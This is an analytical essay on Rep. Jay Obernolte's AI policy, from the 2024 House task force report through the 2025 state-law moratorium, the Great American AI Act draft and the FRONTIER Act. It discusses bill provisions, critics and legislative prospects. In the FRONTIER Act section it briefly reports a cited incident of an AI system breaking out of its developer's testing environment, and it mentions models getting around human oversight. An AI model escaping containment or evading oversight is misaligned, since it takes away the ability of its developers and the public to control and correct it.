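The task force wanted to keep the American standards system, in which private organizations write most technical standards, companies adopt them voluntarily, and NIST contributes research. It also called for more work on how to evaluate AI. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates the system, welcomed the attention. Evaluation is the more urgent part for the hub-and-spoke approach, because the FDA can't require a company to pass a test that nobody has developed.

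The task force recommended that federal agencies tell people when AI plays a part in government decisions and that NIST help develop guidelines for federal AI systems. It also wanted agencies to improve their cybersecurity and their employees' knowledge of AI. Congress can act on these recommendations more easily than on most of the others because it controls the agencies' budgets and duties.

In the chapter on open models, whose weights anyone can download, members found that these models encourage innovation and competition and that there was limited evidence for restricting them. They recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks, including whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Their judgment was about the models of 2024, and it is hard to correct later because a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it.

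The task force also left the copyright question largely open, since courts were still considering whether AI companies could train models on protected works without permission. Its report had no separate chapter on frontier models, so it discussed the most capable systems mostly under national security and open models.

Obernolte told the Ripon Society (2025), a Republican policy group, that the task force's report was probably the most detailed AI policy document from any legislature so far and that future Congresses could use it as a checklist. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) praised the findings for matching its own call for sector-specific, risk-based rules. The Computing Research Association, which represents academic and industrial computer scientists, liked what members wrote about research but wanted legislation to follow (*Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence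 Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report*, 2024). Lieu called the report "only the first step" in a release from the Office of Hakeem Jeffries (2024). Groups with different interests could easily welcome the report because it didn't require anything of them.

### General-purpose models

Sectoral regulation works best when a product clearly belongs to a sector. A chatbot can answer questions about a rash, a lease and a tax return, and no single agency covers all three. Products built on the same model may also share its faults. If a model tends to invent facts, the FDA and a banking regulator could each have to discover this separately, and neither oversees the developer who could fix it.

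The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, made this objection in an April 2023 policy brief on the EU's law. It argued that regulators should cover general-purpose models during development as well as in their final uses, or developers could push the responsibility onto the businesses that buy from them. In later work on the FDA as a model for AI policy, the institute discussed, as one of many options, a new agency to regulate the companies that develop and deploy AI. Obernolte cites the FDA as an existing agency that can handle AI in medicine, while supporters of an "FDA for AI" cite it as a model for making developers prove their models are safe before selling them.

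Obernolte's pacemaker example addresses part of this objection. An invented fact that is a nuisance in a game is dangerous in a medical record, so someone still has to assess each use. The AI Safety Institute could also test a model once and share the results with every agency, which would avoid much of the duplication. In December 2024, Obernolte told MeriTalk that he wanted the institute to lead on testing standards. But a company could decline to take part in the testing, and no sector regulator would have clear authority over the model itself.

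### Catastrophic risks

Some of the worst risks may arise before anyone puts a model into a regulated product. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that dangerous abilities can appear in a new model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that the model can spread through theft or open release. They proposed safety standards for frontier models, reporting requirements that would let regulators see what companies were building, and powers to enforce the standards, possibly including licenses.

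None of this fits easily into the hub-and-spoke approach. FDA approval requirements wouldn't stop someone from using a stolen model to plan a biological attack, because that person wouldn't apply for approval. Criminal law applies to the attacker, but it doesn't require the developer to protect the model or check beforehand what it can do.

The task force proposed monitoring these dangers, evaluating whether AI was making weapons easier to build, and adding rules in small steps as the evidence improved. There was a reasonable case for this in 2024, because RAND's fuller study had weakened its first warning about biological attacks, and early rules could have targeted the wrong danger. But small steps work better for harms that start small, such as a faulty hiring tool, than for a disaster that gives little warning. Obernolte's support for the AI Safety Institute is a better response to that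 risk, because its staff could test some models before release. However, they could not require a company to fix the problems they found.

### Staff and legal authority

In Nextgov's *Obernolte calls on fellow lawmakers to tackle sector-specific AI regulation* (2025), Obernolte acknowledged that "we can't expect all of our sectoral regulators to be experts on AI". He wanted to give them a "toolbox" of testing methods and sandboxes, along with a central repository of ways to evaluate models, so that each agency wouldn't have to invent its own tests. Agencies would still need people who could choose the right test, understand the results and challenge a company's account of them.

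Legal authority is a harder problem, because better tools don't give an agency new powers. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in a 2023 piece for Brookings that existing laws mostly address an industrial economy. The Federal Trade Commission's main law, for example, dates from 1914. Wheeler also warned that separate decisions by agencies would not amount to a national policy.

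In June 2024, the Supreme Court made it riskier for agencies to rely on old laws to regulate AI. Its decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. An agency that applies an old statute to AI now has to persuade a court that its reading is the best one.

The task force recommended a study of existing rules, which could show where agencies lack authority, but only Congress can grant that authority. Obernolte told Nextgov in April 2025 that Congress should write the sectoral approach into law that year. To answer Wheeler, the law would have to give agencies new powers where the old statutes fall short, because telling them to use their existing powers would leave the same gaps.

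## Did Obernolte keep to that approach after 2024?

Obernolte kept to the idea that AI rules should get stricter as the risk rises, but he stopped relying on sector regulators alone. By July 2026 he was sponsoring a bill to regulate the developers of frontier models directly, whatever people used the models for. His position on state law changed more, from defending a ten-year ban on most state AI laws in 2025 to proposing narrower limits in 2026.

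### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill that carried much of President Trump's domestic agenda. The moratorium would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The bill used the definition of AI from the 2021 law that required NIST to write its risk framework. That definition covers almost any software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, including both tenant-screening programs and frontier models.

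The main exception was for laws that treat AI like any other technology. A state could still have sued a company for using a chatbot to defraud its customers, but it could not have enforced most laws written specifically for chatbots.

Obernolte defended the moratorium at a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing on 21 May 2025. The transcript is in the committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026). He said state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in five months. The budget bill also contained $500 million to bring AI into federal agencies, and he thought it made no sense to spend the money while state laws could interfere with the work.

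He denied that the moratorium was a gift to large technology companies, which can afford to comply with many different laws. He wanted to protect "two innovators in a garage". But most bills never become law, so the thousand bills were a poor measure of what those innovators would face. The moratorium would also have blocked state laws that covered only the largest developers and so posed little threat to small ones.

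His argument from data privacy was better. Congress had tried for years to pass a national privacy law, and Obernolte said the main opponents were states that wanted to keep their own. He expected states with AI laws to oppose a national AI law for the same reason. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, instead blamed the companies, saying Republican leaders had killed the last privacy bill as soon as the industry lobbied against it.

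Obernolte said that nobody wanted the moratorium to last ten years and that he hoped for "months, not years". He saw its length as a way to get everyone to negotiate. But it would probably have made AI companies less willing to do so. They have a reason to accept federal rules in exchange for relief from state laws, and the moratorium would have given them that relief without requiring anything in return. Trahan agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for businesses and consumers, but she thought the moratorium would give Congress another reason to delay.

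Democrats also brought up a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. Obernolte told critics to read the bill, because general consumer protection laws would still apply. The text did preserve those laws, but Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of the witnesses, argued that some harms can't be remedied afterwards, so the law has to prevent them. A state that wanted special safety rules for companion chatbots would have had to wait for Congress.

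The moratorium is hard to reconcile with Obernolte's other statements. He had said that Congress should decide issue by issue when to override the states, but the moratorium would have overridden them on nearly every issue, with no federal rules to replace theirs. He also said at the hearing that AI law would last only if both parties supported it, yet Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget bill that the Senate could pass without Democratic votes.

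The House passed the budget bill the next day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was seeking support in November to add a similar ban to the annual defense bill, with Trump's backing. Congress passed the defense bill without it. In December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from them.

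### The January 2026 hearing

A month later, on 14 January 2026, Obernolte chaired a Research and Technology Subcommittee hearing on the administration's AI plan. The only witness was Michael Kratsios, who had testified before him in 2023 as a Scale AI executive and now directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

In his opening statement, published by the House Science Committee, Obernolte called for a federal framework but didn't mention state laws or Trump's order. He linked the administration's plan to the 2024 task force report, since both supported better ways to evaluate AI and more computing power for researchers. He also promised a Great American AI Act that would write CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, into law. He called CAISI a "crucial hub" of technical expertise, so he had kept this part of his hub-and-spoke plan after the change of administration.

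Kratsios defended Trump's order with the argument Obernolte had used in May. He said that large technology companies cope best with a patchwork of state laws (Lima-Strong, 2026, *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*). Zoe Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, called the order unconstitutional and objected to stopping the states from protecting people while Congress did nothing. She did not defend every state law, and said that California's governor had rightly vetoed one bill that went too far.

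Haley Stevens, who had worked with Obernolte in 2024 to get more money for the institute, said the 2026 budget cut NIST's funding by $325 million and eliminated 500 jobs in its laboratory program. NIST can't develop tests for every other regulator if it is losing the people who would write them.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026, just over a year after Trahan attacked the moratorium. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. The sponsors asked for comments before they introduced a bill, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

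The 269-page draft also covered cybersecurity, education and jobs, but its strictest rules were for developers of frontier models. Most companies that only use AI would not have to follow those rules, according to *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm McGuireWoods.

The draft would require frontier-model developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The plan would explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects the model's weights and what it does after an incident. It would also cover risks from models the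 company uses only internally, including the risk that one gets around human oversight. Violations could cost a company up to $1 million a day.

An outside auditor would check twice a year whether the company was following the law and whether its plan was good enough. CAISI would license the auditors and receive their results, according to the longer version of the Roll Call story, which appears on ArcaMax.

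These duties would give CAISI a role that the Institute for Law & AI described as "quasi-regulatory." It also noted that the draft would move CAISI out of NIST and authorize $100 million a year for it. That is ten times the extra money Obernolte and Stevens had requested for the center in 2024. Obernolte's 2024 bill relied on voluntary participation. Under the draft, CAISI would still write voluntary standards, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported, but large developers could not opt out of the audits.

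The draft would also place a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. That division fits Obernolte's view that the risk of most AI depends on its use, but development and use are hard to separate in practice. If a state requires chatbots to discourage self-harm, for example, a company may have to train its model differently. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* raised the same question of where development ends and deployment begins.

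The sponsors said in the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. This meant that similar federal duties would replace the state ones. State attorneys general could enforce the federal duties, but states could no longer write stricter rules. The sponsors said the draft would preempt other laws, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself does not distinguish between the two groups of laws.

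### Objections to the draft

Most of the criticism was about preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. His group had already begun an advertising campaign in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

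House Democrats were divided. The party's commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the problem, McGuireWoods reported. *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws* reported that Ted Lieu, Obernolte's co-chair on the task force, had balked at the preemption requirements before the release. This was a bad sign for Obernolte's hopes of bipartisan support, because few Democrats had worked with him more closely on AI.

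Labor and industry groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements for companies. Days before the draft's release, Trump had signed an order under which federal agencies would review new frontier models only if the developers agreed.

The sponsors replied that the federal government could run transparency and audit rules better than the states could. Trahan said the draft protected workers and held the developers of the most powerful systems accountable. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued that it let states keep protecting children and made sure Congress stayed involved. The three-year limit supports her point about Congress, which would have to act again to keep the preemption. The draft also addresses part of the objection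 to the 2025 moratorium, because this time state laws would give way to federal rules.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026 the same six members introduced the draft's rules for frontier developers as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Biden's 2023 executive order had used the same threshold. The bill sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous three years, and each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

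| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a risk plan; pay for a yearly independent audit; register with the government |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

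The developer would have to publish a report, known in the industry as a model card, on each new model no later than its release. The card would describe the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any tests for catastrophic risk. The developer could black out trade secrets and security details.

A yearly audit would test whether a large developer had followed its own plan. Such an audit would have limited value if the plan was weak, so the commerce department would set minimum requirements for the plans. Very large developers would also need a verifier to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months, and the company would have 14 days to answer the verifier's recommendations. The verifier would then have a week to decide whether the answer was adequate.

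The standard for "adequate" is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This leaves much to the verifier's judgment. A model that could speed up medical research and also help someone build a biological weapon might pass or fail depending on how the verifier estimates two very uncertain quantities. The developer would also choose and pay its verifier, which could encourage leniency. To counter that, the government could revoke the license of a verifier that lost its independence or approved models that later failed the standard. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

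The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model. In the announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and said such incidents should not stay "behind closed doors". But the bill would keep them mostly out of public view, because the reports would go confidentially to the commerce department and to any state attorney general who asked for them, and the department's yearly report to Congress would contain only anonymized totals.

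The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with a new finding. This power would fill a gap in Obernolte's earlier plan, which relied on voluntary testing. It would also protect companies from improvised orders, since no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds.

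The tiers have a weakness at the lower end. A company must pass both the revenue and the spending threshold to move up, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI but earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents but would not need a risk plan or an audit. The commerce department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the bill would not cover those models at all.

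### What the FRONTIER Act would do to state law

The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law on fewer subjects than the June draft, but the preemption would have no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. They could still pass general laws, regulate how people use AI and protect children. California's law on training data would probably survive because it isn't about catastrophic risk.

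The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the bill's targets. The bill doesn't define "new", so those states could argue in court that laws they had already passed impose no new obligations.

The preemption also protects anyone who builds an AI model, including developers too small to have federal duties under the FRONTIER Act. A state could not require safety audits from the $20 billion laboratory, even though the federal government wouldn't require them either. Steinhauser's test is that a national standard should protect as much as it preempts. The bill comes close to passing that test for the largest companies but fails it for smaller developers.

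### A risk-based exception to sectoral regulation

Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as an application of his earlier principle. His office calls it a "national, risk-based framework", and he emphasizes that it focuses on the largest developers and the most advanced models.

The description is fair about risk, since a small developer would have few duties and a very large one would have many. But Obernolte had also argued that risk depends on use. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would assess a model's catastrophic risk across all its uses, even if the company used it only internally. This is a sensible exception to sectoral regulation, since these risks don't belong to any one sector.

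The bill also contains much of what Anderljung and colleagues proposed for frontier models in 2023, but it would license verifiers rather than developers. Large developers would have to register each year and pay a fee before they could build or operate a frontier model, though the bill gives officials no grounds to refuse a registration.

On preemption, the FRONTIER Act is closer than the moratorium to the issue-by-issue approach Obernolte said he preferred. But it gives the sector agencies no new powers or money, although his original plan depended on strengthening them. It also puts a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge of overseeing frontier developers, instead of CAISI, which he had intended as the hub.

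### Where the legislation stands

The House sent H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, and Obernolte sits on both. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Committee approval would not have guaranteed a floor vote. Broadband Breakfast reported on 17 September that none of the 11 AI bills that committees had cleared had reached the House floor.

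Obernolte has been House Republican policy chairman, a party leadership post, since April 2026. The post gives him more influence over the party's positions, but the majority leader, Scalise, decides which bills come to the floor. In 2025, Scalise pushed for a ban on enforcing state AI laws, without the duties for developers that Trahan and the other Democratic sponsors wanted in exchange.

If the FRONTIER Act isn't enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the House that voters elected in November. The majority party there will choose the committee chairs and control the schedule. The bill has three sponsors from each party, so one from either majority could take the lead, but a Democratic lead sponsor would have to win over colleagues who, like Lieu, objected to the preemption in June.
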